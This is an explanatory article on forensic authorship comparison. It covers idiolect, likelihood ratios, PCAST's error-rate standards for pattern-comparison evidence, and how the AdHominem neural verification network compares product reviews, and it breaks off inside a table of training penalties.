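# Machine-based forensic authorship comparison: error rates, expert oversight and admissibility

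## What does forensic authorship comparison claim to show?

Forensic authorship comparison examines a disputed text alongside writing known to be by a particular person, to help investigators or a court decide whether that person also wrote the disputed text. Linguists usually date the field to 1968, when Jan Svartvik examined the statements that police had taken from Timothy Evans, who was hanged in Britain in 1950 for killing his baby daughter. The real killer was John Christie, who lived in the same house. *Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness* (Coulthard, 2004) recounts that Svartvik found measurable differences in grammar between the incriminating passages and the rest. Linguists have since worked on blackmail letters, wills, suicide notes, text messages and records of police interviews, mostly by reading them closely, though software can now do part of this work.

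Suppose the manager of a small housing charity receives an anonymous 120-word email threatening to publish her home address unless she resigns by "friday". Police suspect a bookkeeper she dismissed a month earlier, and the charity gives them forty work emails that he certainly wrote. Forensic linguists call the threat the questioned text and the forty emails the known texts. The police want a forensic linguist to tell them whether the bookkeeper wrote the threat.

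### Verification and attribution

This is a problem of authorship verification, which means deciding whether a text and a set of known texts have the same author. If the police had named three suspects and had good grounds for thinking that one of them must be the writer, the problem would have been attribution, or choosing among listed candidates. Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* that any attribution problem breaks down into verification problems, one for each candidate.

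Verification is harder than attribution. In attribution, the analyst compares several candidates and only has to find the closest. With a single suspect, the analyst has to decide whether the match is close enough. Grant (2022), in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, observes that nobody has a principled measure of how far apart two styles are, or a threshold beyond which two texts must have different authors. The analyst also has to assume that the known texts represent how the suspect writes. Forty emails make that assumption safer than one would, but these are polite messages about invoices, and the threat differs from them in both tone and subject.

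Attribution fails if the real writer is not on the list of candidates, because a method that always picks the closest candidate will then pick an innocent one. Grant therefore holds the police responsible for showing that the list is complete, and suggests that the linguist make the opinion conditional on the list, saying that among these candidates the evidence is strongest for this one.

### Idiolect, and why it is not a fingerprint

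Either task makes sense only if people differ in how they write and each person stays fairly consistent. Linguists call one person's version of a language an idiolect. In Coulthard's standard statement of the idea, every native speaker has a distinct idiolect, which shows in the choices they make in texts. Anyone can use any word, but each person keeps choosing the same combinations.

Coulthard's best-known illustration is the Unabomber, who posted bombs to American academics and airline staff between 1978 and 1995 and then had newspapers publish his 35,000-word manifesto. FBI analysts matched its wording to papers from the cabin of Theodore Kaczynski. A linguist for the defence objected that anyone might use expressions such as "clearly", "moreover" and "at any rate", and singled out twelve of them. The FBI then searched the web and found about three million documents containing at least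 one of the twelve, but only 69 containing them all, and all 69 were copies of the manifesto. This striking result proves somewhat less than it seems to, because few web pages run to 35,000 words and a short page has little room for twelve particular expressions.

Nini and colleagues propose that idiolects exist because repetition turns a sequence of words into a single unit that a person produces without thinking, and each person has repeated different sequences. One academic habitually writes "it is known that", another "it is well established that". Nini derives from this a Principle of Linguistic Individuality, that no two people have an identical grammar at any given time. Even if the principle is true, 120 words may not be enough to reveal the difference.

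Not every case needs so strong a claim. Grant distinguishes population-level distinctiveness, where one person's habits differ from everyone else's, from pairwise distinctiveness, where two writers differ from each other. A linguist needs only the pairwise kind to show that the bookkeeper and one named colleague write differently, but needs the population kind to pick the bookkeeper out from all possible senders. Grant argues that only large-scale testing can establish the population kind. The research data closest to the bookkeeper's emails come from the collapsed energy company Enron. Johnson and Wright (2014), in *Identifying idiolect in forensic authorship attribution*, looked for idiolects in 63,369 emails by 176 of its staff. Grant cites later work by Wright on the same company's emails, which gives some support to the idea that certain people are more distinctive than others. If so,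 an average success rate over many writers may be a poor guide to how reliably a linguist can identify this bookkeeper.

The phrase "linguistic fingerprint" suggests much more than this, and Coulthard calls it "unhelpful, if not actually misleading". Coulthard argues that a fingerprint contains all the information needed for identification (though prints from crime scenes are often smudged and incomplete), while even a long text gives only a partial view of its writer's idiolect. The texts in criminal cases are also short. Coulthard says most threatening letters and suicide notes are well under 200 words, and Grant reports an average of 248 words for the criminal texts that Germany's federal police examined between 2002 and 2005. Unlike a finger's ridges, a person's writing changes with topic, recipient, formality and mood. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) notes that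 people can now also have a chatbot mask their style or imitate someone else's.

### Ways of comparing texts

An expert working by hand reads the questioned and known texts and lists the features on which they agree or differ. For the bookkeeper, the list might include day names without a capital, "alot" as one word, and messages that open with a surname and no greeting. The expert makes a new list for each case, which may include anything from spelling to how a message is organised. Grant calls this the stylistic approach. A jury can follow it easily, but two experts may choose different features, and Grant finds the step from the list to the conclusion sometimes unclear. A shared feature also means little until someone finds out how common it is, and plenty of people write "alot". Coulthard checked how common a feature was in the case of Derek Bentley, whose murder conviction was quashed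 on appeal in 1998. Bentley's supposed confession contained the word order "I then". In a 1.5-million-word collection of spoken English, ordinary speakers preferred "then I", and "I then" was typical of police language.

Stylometry replaces the expert's list with features that a computer can count in any text, such as average word length or the share of punctuation marks. A statistical model then compares the counts. Ishihara (2017), in *Strength of forensic text comparison evidence from stylometric features*, distinguished same-author from different-author comparisons with about 76% accuracy using 500-word samples, and about 94% using 2,500-word samples. The threat to the charity manager has 120 words. A method based on counting can still be unsound. In the early 1990s, British and Irish defence teams won cases with a technique called CUSUM, which plotted sentence length against the number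 of very short words, until at least five studies published between 1992 and 1994 discredited it. Counts can also accidentally reflect subject matter. Many systems count short strings of characters, and Nini and colleagues give the example of "f th", which occurs in "if the" but also in "elf theme" and "grief therapy".

Neural networks do not use the list. Developers train a network on many texts whose authors they know (in some cases, product reviews), adjusting it until it converts texts by one writer into similar rows of numbers and texts by different writers into dissimilar ones. To compare two new texts, the software converts both and measures how close the two rows are. AdHominem, a network of this type, came first in the 2020 verification contest at PAN, a long-running series of competitions in text analysis. The drawback is that the numbers don't correspond to writing habits that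 a witness could point out to a jury. Researchers can also combine counted features with a network, as in *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026).

### Two hypotheses and the ways to be wrong

Whichever method the linguist uses, the findings bear on two competing hypotheses. The prosecution's is that the bookkeeper wrote the threatening email, and the defence's is that someone else did. The defence's hypothesis has to specify a particular person or at least a relevant population, meaning the people who could have written the email if the bookkeeper did not.

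Neither hypothesis is about guilt. *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) distinguishes hypotheses about the source of a piece of evidence, the activity that produced it and the offence itself, and leaves the offence to the jury. The bookkeeper might have drafted the words for a friend who sent them without his knowledge. Grant adds that "author" can mean the person who supplied the source material, put the words together, revised them or signed the text. A linguist needs some reason to think that one person composed the text before comparing it with anyone's style.

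A verdict from the linguist or the software can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a finding that one person wrote texts that are really by two, and it may implicate an innocent person. A false negative is a finding that two people wrote texts that are really by one, and it may clear the person who wrote the threat. The false positive rate is the share of different-author pairs that a method wrongly attributes to one author. The false negative rate is the share of same-author pairs that it wrongly attributes to two.

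A result can also be inconclusive, meaning that the examiner or system declines to give a verdict. How testers count these results can change the error rate considerably. In a hypothetical test on 100 pairs of texts by different authors, a method might give no verdict on 60 pairs, correctly separate 36 and wrongly match 4. Its false positive rate would be 4% if all the pairs were counted, but 10% if the inconclusive results were excluded.

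### The likelihood ratio and the number of possible authors

A bare verdict doesn't show how strong the evidence was, so many forensic scientists prefer the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the evidence if the candidate wrote the questioned text, divided by its probability if someone else did.

LR = P(evidence, if the bookkeeper wrote it) ÷ P(evidence, if someone else wrote it)

The top line measures similarity, or how well the threat fits the bookkeeper's habits, and the bottom line measures typicality, or how well it fits other people's. If 80% of the bookkeeper's messages of this kind would show the features found in the threat, against 8% of messages by other people in the relevant population, the likelihood ratio is 10. If 80% of other people's messages showed them too, the ratio would be 1, and even an exact match would support neither side. A ratio below 1 favours the defence.

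A ratio of 10 means that the evidence is ten times as probable if the bookkeeper wrote the threat as it is if someone else did. It does not mean that he is ten times as likely to be the writer as not. To get from one to the other, as *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* (2024) sets out, one multiplies the odds that held before the evidence arrived (the prior odds) by the likelihood ratio, which gives the odds afterwards (the posterior odds):

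prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

A likelihood ratio of 10 multiplies the prior odds by 10. If only two people could have sent the email and both are equally likely at the outset, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the posterior odds are 10 to 1, a probability of 10/11, or about 91%. If 1,000 people could have sent it, the prior odds are 1 to 999 and the posterior odds are 10 to 999, a probability of 10/1,009, or about 1%.

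| Possible authors, all equally likely beforehand | Probability after a likelihood ratio of 10 | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 91% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 10 |
| 10 | 53% | 90 |
| 100 | 9% | 990 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9,990 |

Counting people makes the drop easy to see. If 8% of people write messages with these features, then about 80 of the 999 others would do so, and the bookkeeper is one of roughly 81 people who write this way.

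These sums keep the ratio at 10, but it may differ in real cases. If there is a single named rival, the denominator should describe that rival's writing, and the ratio could be much higher or lower. Possible authors are also not all equally likely. The bookkeeper's grievance, for example, counts against him before anyone looks at his writing. Coulthard expects such information to cut the field in most cases to fewer than a dozen people, and often to two. The field can be far larger when the suspect comes out of a search. Grant describes an experiment in which software, given one anonymous forum post, looked for other posts by the same person among 114,000 writers. It placed some in its top thirty results 47.9% of the time. A likelihood ratio of 10 counts for almost nothing against a suspect whom the police found in that way.

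According to *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison*, an expert cannot calculate posterior odds, because the expert does not know the prior odds, which depend on what the judge or jury already believes. The paper also argues that the expert should not state posterior odds in any case, because they address the question the court must answer.

Forensic casework has been slow to adopt numerical likelihood ratios. In 2022 Grant knew of no report of one in a case about a written text. Free software for calculating them now exists, including the package that *idiolect* (Nini, 2026) describes. The leading neural systems still do not produce likelihood ratios by themselves. Two of them, LUAR and STAR, output a similarity score (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026, *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*). A score of 0.8 from either system does not mean an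 80% chance that the same person wrote both texts.

### Two senses of "reliable"

"Reliable" means different things to lawyers and scientists. The Criminal Practice Directions for England and Wales, in the 2015 version that Grant quotes, require expert evidence to have a "sufficiently reliable scientific basis". There the word means trustworthy, and the factors a judge may weigh include the validity of the method and the safety of the inference. In the sciences, reliability often means only that the same input gives the same output. Software that answered "same author" for every pair of texts would be perfectly consistent but useless. The scientific sense is clearer when called repeatability (one examiner or system reaches the same answer twice) or reproducibility (different examiners reach the same answer), which leaves "reliability" for the courts' meaning.

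Authorship comparison software does not always give the same score when run twice on the same texts. LUAR draws a random passage from each segment of a text, so its score can change from one run to the next. Nini and colleagues ran LUAR, AdHominem and two other methods five times each and averaged the results. An expert who ran such a system only once on the bookkeeper's emails would not have shown that a second run would agree with the first.

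## What did reviews of forensic science find about pattern comparison?

In authorship comparison, as in fingerprint, firearm, shoeprint and hair comparison, an expert compares a trace from a crime with a sample from a suspect and judges whether they share a source. American courts long took the accuracy of these methods largely on trust, until DNA testing began to clear people whom such evidence had helped to convict. DNA testing had cleared 342 people by 2016, according to *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which advised Barack Obama. Roughly half of those cases had involved expert testimony that rested on untested methods or overstated their accuracy.

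In 2004 an FBI examiner declared with "100 percent certainty" that a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, but it belonged to another man.

### The 2009 report

*Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), a National Research Council review commissioned by Congress, concluded that nuclear DNA analysis was the only forensic method rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for US federal judges, summarises why other methods fell short. Examiners relied on personal judgement, and few studies had tested how often they were right. Nobody had collected data on how common most features were, so it was hard to tell how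 much weight a shared feature deserved. Laboratories did too little to shield examiners from irrelevant information about the case, and examiners had no regular way of learning about their mistakes.

The 2009 report did not settle what a method must do to count as valid or which methods had done so. PCAST took up both questions after President Obama asked it in 2015 what else scientists could do.

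### Two kinds of validity

PCAST reviewed more than 2,000 papers and distinguished foundational validity from validity as applied, which courts had tended to conflate. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. It has validity as applied if a competent examiner has used it properly in the case at hand.

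Foundational validity requires a consistent procedure for picking out features, comparing them, and applying a rule for when two samples are similar enough to count as a match. It also requires several independent studies that measure the method's false positive rate and its sensitivity, which is the share of same-source pairs it correctly matches. A method with a false negative rate of 10% has a sensitivity of 90%.

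Validity as applied requires that the examiner has passed realistic tests and hands over the notes and results for others to check. The examiner must also tell the court the error rates from the foundational studies and show that the samples in those studies resemble the ones in the case. In an example from the National Academies, a well-qualified fingerprint examiner compares a print more smudged than any in the studies. The method is sound, but nobody knows how often it works on such prints.

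PCAST accepted only tests with known answers as evidence of accuracy. It rejected certification, professional codes and long experience as substitutes because examiners seldom find out whether their casework conclusions were right. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified to an error rate of one in 11 million cases, because the bureau had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. The witness had assumed that every mistake came to light. Jurors tend to believe such figures. In an online experiment that PCAST cites, mock jurors guessed that fingerprint examiners wrongly match two people's prints about once in 5.5 million comparisons.

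### How to test a method that depends on judgement

PCAST called a method objective if its steps are standardised and quantified in enough detail that a machine, or a person using little or no judgement, could carry them out. Researchers can validate an objective method by measuring the accuracy and consistency of each step. In a subjective method, an examiner decides which features matter and how much similarity is enough. Nobody can inspect those decisions directly, so PCAST treated the whole procedure as a black box in the examiner's head. Researchers have to give many examiners many problems with known answers and count the errors. PCAST set six conditions for such validation studies:

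- The researchers use enough examiners and samples to estimate error rates, and the samples match real cases in quality and come from relevant populations.
- Neither the examiners nor anyone they deal with knows the right answers.
- The researchers fix the design and the analysis in advance and do not alter them after seeing the results.
- People with no stake in the outcome run or oversee the study.
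- Other scientists can get the data, software and results.
- Separate groups carry out several studies and reach similar conclusions.

The design of the test problems matters as much as their number. Many older firearms studies gave examiners a set of bullets and a set of guns that always included the right gun, so examiners could find some answers by elimination. PCAST found that studies with this "closed-set" design had underestimated the false positive rate by more than 100-fold.

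### PCAST's verdicts

PCAST evaluated six methods in detail. For a seventh, hair comparison, it reviewed the evidence that the Justice Department had put forward.

| Method | PCAST's verdict in 2016 | Error figures PCAST gave |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person, or a simple mixture of two | Valid, objective | Chance matches extremely rare; human error much more common |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Examiners' own interpretation not valid; some software valid within limits | Software tested adequately for up to three people, where the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA |
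| Fingerprints from crime scenes | Valid, subjective | False positives could be as high as 1 in 306 or 1 in 18, depending on the study |
| Firearms | Fell short, with only one suitable study | 1 in 66, and could be as high as 1 in 46 |
| Bitemarks | Far from valid | False positives typically above 10% |
| Shoeprints, matched to one particular shoe | Not valid | No suitable studies |
| Hair under the microscope | Department's evidence did not establish validity | 9 of 80 matches in FBI casework were wrong |

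The hair figure, unlike the others, is the share of declared matches that were wrong. FBI scientists tested the DNA of 80 pairs of hairs that their colleagues had found indistinguishable, and 9 pairs (11%) came from different people. Calculating a false positive rate would also require the number of different-source pairs that the examiners had correctly told apart.

Fingerprint examination was the only method dependent on human judgement that passed PCAST's review, on the basis of two studies. In the first, which FBI scientists and collaborators published in 2011, 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. The researchers made the different-source pairs hard by searching a database of 58 million fingerprints for close lookalikes. Examiners made 6 false positives in 3,628 conclusive comparisons of different-source pairs, a rate of 0.17%. In the second, by the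 Miami-Dade police in 2014, examiners made 42 false positives in 995 such comparisons, or 4.2%. The Miami-Dade researchers suspected that 35 of the 42 were clerical errors. Excluding those would cut the rate to 0.7%, but PCAST refused, because researchers who discard errors after seeing the results can make almost any method look good.

The two rates differ by a factor of about 25, and PCAST did not explain the gap. A court therefore cannot quote a single "fingerprint error rate", even for a method that passed. PCAST also noted that the examiners in both studies knew they were being tested, and that irrelevant details in real casework might push the error rate higher. In a small 2006 experiment, the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched in a real case five years earlier. The examiners were told that these were the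 prints from the Mayfield mistake, and four of the five no longer called them a match.

### Two rules for reporting error rates

PCAST told examiners to calculate the false positive rate from conclusive answers only, which gave 10% rather than 4% in the earlier example of 100 pairs. In PCAST's extreme example, 1,000 tests produce 990 inconclusive results, 10 false positives and no correct answers. The error rate is then 1% of all tests but 100% of conclusive ones. PCAST reasoned that evidence used against a defendant will typically come from a conclusive examination, so the jury needs to know how often conclusive answers are wrong.

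PCAST's second rule was that juries should hear the upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate, which is roughly the highest rate that is plausible given the results. A study tests only a sample, so the rate it finds may be lower than the true one.

Suppose that a method makes no errors in 100 independent trials with different-source pairs. If its true false positive rate is p, the chance of getting through one trial without an error is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through all 100 is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 100 times. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

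(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.030

A method with a true error rate of 3% would still have a one-in-twenty chance of making no errors in 100 trials. PCAST advised telling the jury that the rate could be as high as 3%, or 1 in 33, not that it was zero. After 10 trials without an error, the upper bound is 26%, and it takes 299 to bring it down to 1%. Other standard formulas give upper bounds from 1.9% to 3.2% for the 100 trials, and PCAST accepted any of them.

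The calculation works only if the trials are independent. A hundred pairs of texts from the same five writers would not be independent trials, since one unusually distinctive writer could affect dozens of them. PCAST similarly criticized some tests of DNA software for using many mixtures from only a few sets of people.

PCAST also said that a reliable method's false positive rate should certainly be below 5%, and perhaps far lower. The Miami-Dade rate of 4.2% is under that limit, but its upper bound of 5.4% is not.

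### Objections and replies

The FBI (2016) responded on the day of publication, suggesting that PCAST had overlooked relevant studies. The Justice Department said that PCAST had omitted "numerous" suitable studies and that this discredited the whole evaluation. PCAST invited the department and others to name them. In an addendum, PCAST (2017) reported that 26 parties had replied, citing more than 400 papers, most of which it had already read. None named another suitable black-box study of firearms, although one researcher defended an earlier study of eight FBI examiners. By PCAST's account, the department said in late December that it had no further studies to offer. This answers the objection for the evidence available in 2016.

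The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents prosecutors, wrote to Obama to dispute the logic of PCAST's report. According to the National Academies' summary, the association argued that some methods rest on experience rather than science and do not need validation studies. PCAST replied that none of its critics had proposed another way to find out whether a subjective method works. One suggestion is that a second examiner repeat the comparison without knowing the first one's answer. The National Academies observe that this would mostly measure agreement, and two examiners can agree on a wrong answer.

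Some fingerprint specialists compared themselves to doctors, who often treat patients based on experience when firm evidence is lacking. PCAST answered that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and that no rule of evidence requires their decisions to rest on reliable methods. The specialists also worried that black-box studies would use up money needed to develop objective methods. PCAST partly agreed. Where studies had already validated a subjective method, it preferred to spend the money on objective ones. It added that a discipline without such studies could also drop its subjective method and develop an objective one.

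In 2021 the Department of Justice published a statement rejecting PCAST's claims that pattern comparison belongs to metrology (the science of measurement), that only studies meeting the full set of design criteria can validate a method, and that only black-box studies can establish error rates. On the first claim, the Department pointed out that the standard vocabulary of metrology defines measurement as obtaining the value of a quantity. It argued that examiners are not measuring anything, because they mostly look at features and state their conclusions in words such as "source identification".

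The department may be right about the definition, but an examiner who says that two prints came from the same finger is either right or wrong, and researchers can count the errors whether or not the work is measurement. The department itself stressed that expert evidence has to be reliable whatever kind of knowledge it draws on. Its second complaint is stronger as a criticism of how PCAST presented its criteria, because PCAST applied them less strictly than it stated them. PCAST found that fingerprint examination met them, although the FBI had run one of the two studies and the other had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In the addendum, it left judges to decide whether one good firearms study, backed by several flawed ones, was legally sufficient.

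Other critics want more statistics. The National Academies cite the forensic scientist Geoffrey Morrison and the legal scholar David Kaye among those who would use likelihood ratios instead of stating that two samples share a source. The case is clearest when the evidence falls on a continuous scale. If a program scores the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1 and declares a match at 0.70, scores of 0.71 and 0.99 are both reported as matches, although the second may be far stronger evidence. Scores of 0.69 and 0.71 get opposite results despite being almost the same. A likelihood ratio would preserve the differences in strength between these scores.

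PCAST's approach can accommodate part of this. PCAST asked examiners to report the strength of the particular match where they could, and it accepted DNA software that produces likelihood ratios. It also showed how to get a likelihood ratio from a plain verdict by dividing sensitivity by the false positive rate. The FBI fingerprint study found a sensitivity of 92.5% and a false positive rate of 0.17%, which gives a ratio of about 560 for a declared match, or about 280 using the upper bound on the false positive rate. This ratio is an average, so it gives a clear print and a barely usable one the same weight.

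### The dispute over inconclusive answers

Statisticians also disagree about what to do with inconclusive answers, and the choice can swamp every other consideration. Researchers can keep them in the total and treat them as harmless, leave them out as PCAST did, or count them as errors. In the two fingerprint studies, examiners gave 455 and 403 inconclusive answers on different-source pairs. The three methods of counting give these false positive rates:

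| Study | Inconclusives kept in the total as harmless | Inconclusives left out | Inconclusives counted as false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2011 | 0.15% | 0.17% | 11.3% |
| Miami-Dade, 2014 | 3.0% | 4.2% | 31.8% |

PCAST used the middle column, which leaves out inconclusive answers, for its main figures. (The National Academies mistakenly state in a footnote that PCAST wanted inconclusive answers treated as false positives, which contradicts their own summary of the rule.) The right-hand column, which does count them as false positives, overstates the danger to defendants, since an examiner who declines to answer has not accused anybody. But leaving them out can make the published error rate too low for the cases that reach court, because an examiner who knows that it is a test can answer "inconclusive" on the hard pairs and then give firm answers on equally hard pairs in casework.

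In 2020, Heike Hofmann, Alicia Carriquiry and Susan Vanderplas examined how firearms studies treat inconclusive answers. They concluded that much more work was needed before they could confidently state an error rate. Kori Khan and Carriquiry later pointed out that examiners volunteer for these studies and that many drop out or skip questions. If the weaker examiners are the ones who leave, the studies understate the profession's error rate. Researchers who test a method should therefore publish the number of inconclusive and missing answers alongside the errors, so that readers can calculate error rates in more than one way.

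### What the 2025 manual tells judges

The National Academies' advice to judges mostly follows the 2009 and 2016 reports, though the Academies do not rule on these disputes. They identify four recurring weaknesses in methods other than DNA: a lack of data on how rare the features are, heavy reliance on judgement, too few well-designed studies, and examiners who use a method for a more ambitious purpose than anyone has tested. For instance, a method might be good enough to show that two samples have different sources, but not that they have the same one.

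They also warn judges that the word "match" can suggest to a jury that two samples must share a source, when the examiner has only found them similar. A witness's claim to have examined 5,000 items without seeing such a close resemblance is not evidence of accuracy. Judges should also be careful with older rulings, because many predate the two reports.

A judge can admit the evidence, exclude it or admit it with limits, such as confining the expert to the known error rate or forbidding claims of certainty. The side that offers the expert has to show that the method is sound and that the expert applied it properly. Under the 2023 amendment to the federal rule on expert evidence, a judge may not leave those questions to the jury. The National Academies acknowledge that courts still often admit pattern evidence without limits.

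### From fingerprints to text

Authorship comparison is not among PCAST's seven methods or the four techniques that the National Academies explain at length (fingerprints, handwriting, firearms and bitemarks). The National Academies' 2009 conclusion applies to authorship comparison only because it covers every forensic method except DNA analysis.

PCAST did not evaluate handwriting either. It only mentioned handwriting as an example of pattern comparison and named document examination as a field that others could assess in the same way, although the National Academies include handwriting among the disciplines that PCAST found deficient. An evaluation of handwriting comparison would be of little help here anyway, because examiners study the shape of the letters to find out who held the pen, and letter shapes are no evidence of who chose the words of an email.

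PCAST said that its approach could apply to any pattern-comparison method, including future ones that might identify people by their internet browsing. Like browsing, writing style is a trace of behaviour rather than of the body, and several of PCAST's findings apply to it directly.

PCAST found that evidence of unique patterns does not establish how accurately examiners can match them. It describes a researcher who compared the soles of 39 pairs of the same running shoe, all worn by one runner, and found small differences between them. The study could not show whether an examiner would match a smeared print at a crime scene to the right shoe. The same objection applies to Nini's principle that no two people have an identical grammar, which does not establish how often a linguist or a program would attribute a threat to the wrong person.

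Realistic samples are at least as important for text. Just as error rates for clear fingerprints do not apply to smudged ones, error rates for long, tidy documents would not apply to a short, angry email. Text is probably the harder case because people write differently to different readers, so researchers would have to test each combination of text types that comes up in court. The closed-set problem also applies to text. If the true author is always on the list, an experiment cannot measure how often a method would accuse an innocent person when that author is missing.

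Fingerprint examiners' error rate of 1 in 306 does not apply to linguists or software, and the tiny probabilities in DNA analysis depend on a biological model of inheritance that language does not have. The National Academies do think other disciplines could copy some of the strengths of DNA analysis, especially data on how common each feature is and measured error rates.

The way to measure those error rates depends on whether the method is subjective or objective. A linguist who draws up a new list of features for each case uses a subjective method, so by PCAST's standard many linguists would have to judge many pairs of texts with known authors before a court could call the approach valid. A program that counts a fixed set of features and applies a fixed threshold is objective, and researchers could check each step.

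A neural network is harder to classify. Once its developers have fixed the software and the threshold, it runs without human judgement, which makes it objective by PCAST's definition. Its output is a number, so it also avoids the Justice Department's objection about measurement. But researchers can check little of how it picks out features, because the resulting numbers do not correspond to writing habits that anyone could name. In practice they have to test it as they would test a human examiner, by giving it many pairs of texts and counting the mistakes. People still choose which known texts to use, how to clean them up and where to set the threshold. A test that leaves out those choices measures the software but not the way a laboratory would use it.

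Automated methods still need testing, as disputes over DNA software show. In a murder case in New York State, two competing programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, gave conflicting results on whether a sample contained a trace of the defendant's DNA, and the judge excluded the evidence for lack of adequate validation. TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, told PCAST that tests were unnecessary because the mathematics made it impossible for the program to implicate someone wrongly. PCAST replied that likelihood ratios are mathematically sound, but any program that calculates them makes assumptions about its data that can be wrong.

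## How does a neural network compare two short reviews?

A neural network needs no judgement from an examiner after training, so any mistaken assumptions lie in its design and its training data. AdHominem is a good system to check for them because Boenninghoff, Hessler and colleagues released its code and set out its layers and formulas in *Explainable Authorship Verification in Social Media via Attention-based Similarity Learning* (2019). Developers have since moved to networks that start from a pretrained language model, and by 2026 AdHominem's design was an older method for newer systems to beat. Many of those systems still compare texts as rows of numbers, as AdHominem did.

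### Nine million product reviews

AdHominem grew out of a simpler network called HRSN. In *Similarity Learning for Authorship Verification in Social Media*, Boenninghoff, Nickel and colleagues (2019) trained HRSN on about 9,300 verification problems from a mix of novels, essays, tweets, emails and other genres. They planned to get far more data from Amazon reviews. In *Experiments with Neural Networks for Small and Large Scale Authorship Verification*, Hosseinia and Mukherjee (2018) had already compared pairs of Amazon reviews with a neural network, but their 9,000 pairs came from only 300 reviewers.

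The AdHominem dataset contains only reviews of 80 to 1,000 tokens, where a token is a word, an abbreviation or a punctuation mark. It has 9,052,606 reviews by 784,649 authors, or about 11.5 reviews each, in 24 product categories. The average review has 282 tokens. The 120-word threat to the charity manager would be long enough to include, but a two-line text message would not.

Boenninghoff and colleagues conceded that Amazon reviews are not forensic texts "from a law enforcement/criminal point of view", but used them because they knew of no forensic collection of comparable size. Reviews also contain many spelling mistakes and other visible writing habits. Each is labelled with its author and product category, so the team could study the effect of topic within a single genre. Very few reviewers try to hide who they are, which makes comparison simpler.

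That last advantage is a drawback in casework, where the writer of a threat has good reason to disguise their style. The team also advised training a network on only one genre at a time, because people write very differently in a WhatsApp message and a job application, for example. By that advice, a network trained on reviews should not be used on angry emails. The team suggested that developers could adapt AdHominem with a smaller set of forensic texts, but the paper reports no test of this.

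### From characters to one row of numbers

The paper's example is a pair of reviews by one person, 120 and 130 tokens long. The first includes a joke about Donald Trump and the spellings "cuz", "w/" and "soooo". The second praises a film and complains about "capitalist drones (mid level managers)". In both, the writer uses a catchphrase and then explains it in brackets. A human reader would soon suspect a single author, although the two reviews share only 15.7% of their tokens.

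AdHominem puts both reviews through the same network. Engineers call this design Siamese because it is equivalent to two identical networks that share all their parameters, the numbers set during training. It dates from a 1993 system for checking handwritten signatures. If the parameters differed, two reviews could get very different outputs merely because different networks had processed them. Sharing parameters also means that swapping the reviews does not change the result.

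Before the network processes a review, ordinary software splits it into sentences and tokens. The software also replaces each web address, email address or phone number with a generic marker, on the reasoning that including a phone number may be a habit but the number itself is not.

The first stage builds a row of numbers, called a vector, for each word. Every character has its own vector. A filter slides along the word and combines a few neighbouring characters at a time, and the network keeps the highest value that each part of the filter produces. The result reflects spelling, prefixes and suffixes. The network joins this result to a second vector for the whole word, taken from fastText, a public collection.

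The character stage matters most for unusual spellings. The team cut the vocabulary from about 7.4 million distinct tokens to 317,712 by dropping any that occurred fewer than 20 times. A rare misspelling therefore has no word vector of its own, but its characters still affect the result. HRSN worked only with whole words and would have lost that information.

The second stage turns the words of a sentence into one vector. It uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes words in order and updates a running summary by controlling how much old information to keep and how much new to add. AdHominem runs one LSTM forwards and another backwards, so the vector for "cuz" also reflects the words on either side of it.

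The network then has to combine these word vectors. HRSN simply took the state of its LSTM at the end of the sentence, so anything useful from the first few words had to survive all the later updates. AdHominem instead takes a weighted average of all the word vectors. A small calculation, whose parameters also come from training, gives each word a score, and the network converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

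weight of a word = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all words in the sentence

If a three-word sentence had scores of 2, 1 and 0, the attention weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each weight is that word's share of an average, and it does not show whether the word made the two reviews look more alike or less.

The third stage repeats the procedure on the sentence vectors. Another pair of LSTMs processes them, and a second set of attention weights averages them into one vector for the review. A final layer converts this into the vector that the system compares, in which every number lies between −1 and 1. This vector has the same length whether the review has 80 tokens or 1,000.

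AdHominem then measures the ordinary straight-line distance between the two vectors, y₁ and y₂:

d = √[(first number of y₁ − first number of y₂)² + (second number of y₁ − second number of y₂)² + …]

If each vector had only two numbers, say (0.9, −0.4) and (0.1, 0.2), the differences would be 0.8 and −0.6, and the distance would be √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1. The distance between the two reviews that mention Trump and the film was 1.66.

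### Training with two thresholds

The distance means nothing until training has given the parameters useful values. During training, the network processes pairs whose authorship is known, and a formula called the loss gives each pair a penalty. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters in every layer to reduce the penalties. AdHominem's loss has two thresholds, 1 for same-author pairs and 3 for different-author pairs:

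loss = a × max(d − 1, 0)² + (1 − a) × max(3 − d, 0)²

Here a is 1 if one person wrote both reviews and 0 if two people did, so only one half of the formula applies to any pair. A same-author pair adds a penalty if its distance is above 1, and a different-author pair adds one if its distance is below 3. Squaring makes the penalty grow quickly as the distance moves further past the limit.

| Distance between the reviews | Penalty if one person wrote both | Penalty if two people wrote them |
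|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 4.84 |
| 1.66 | 0.44 | 1.80 |
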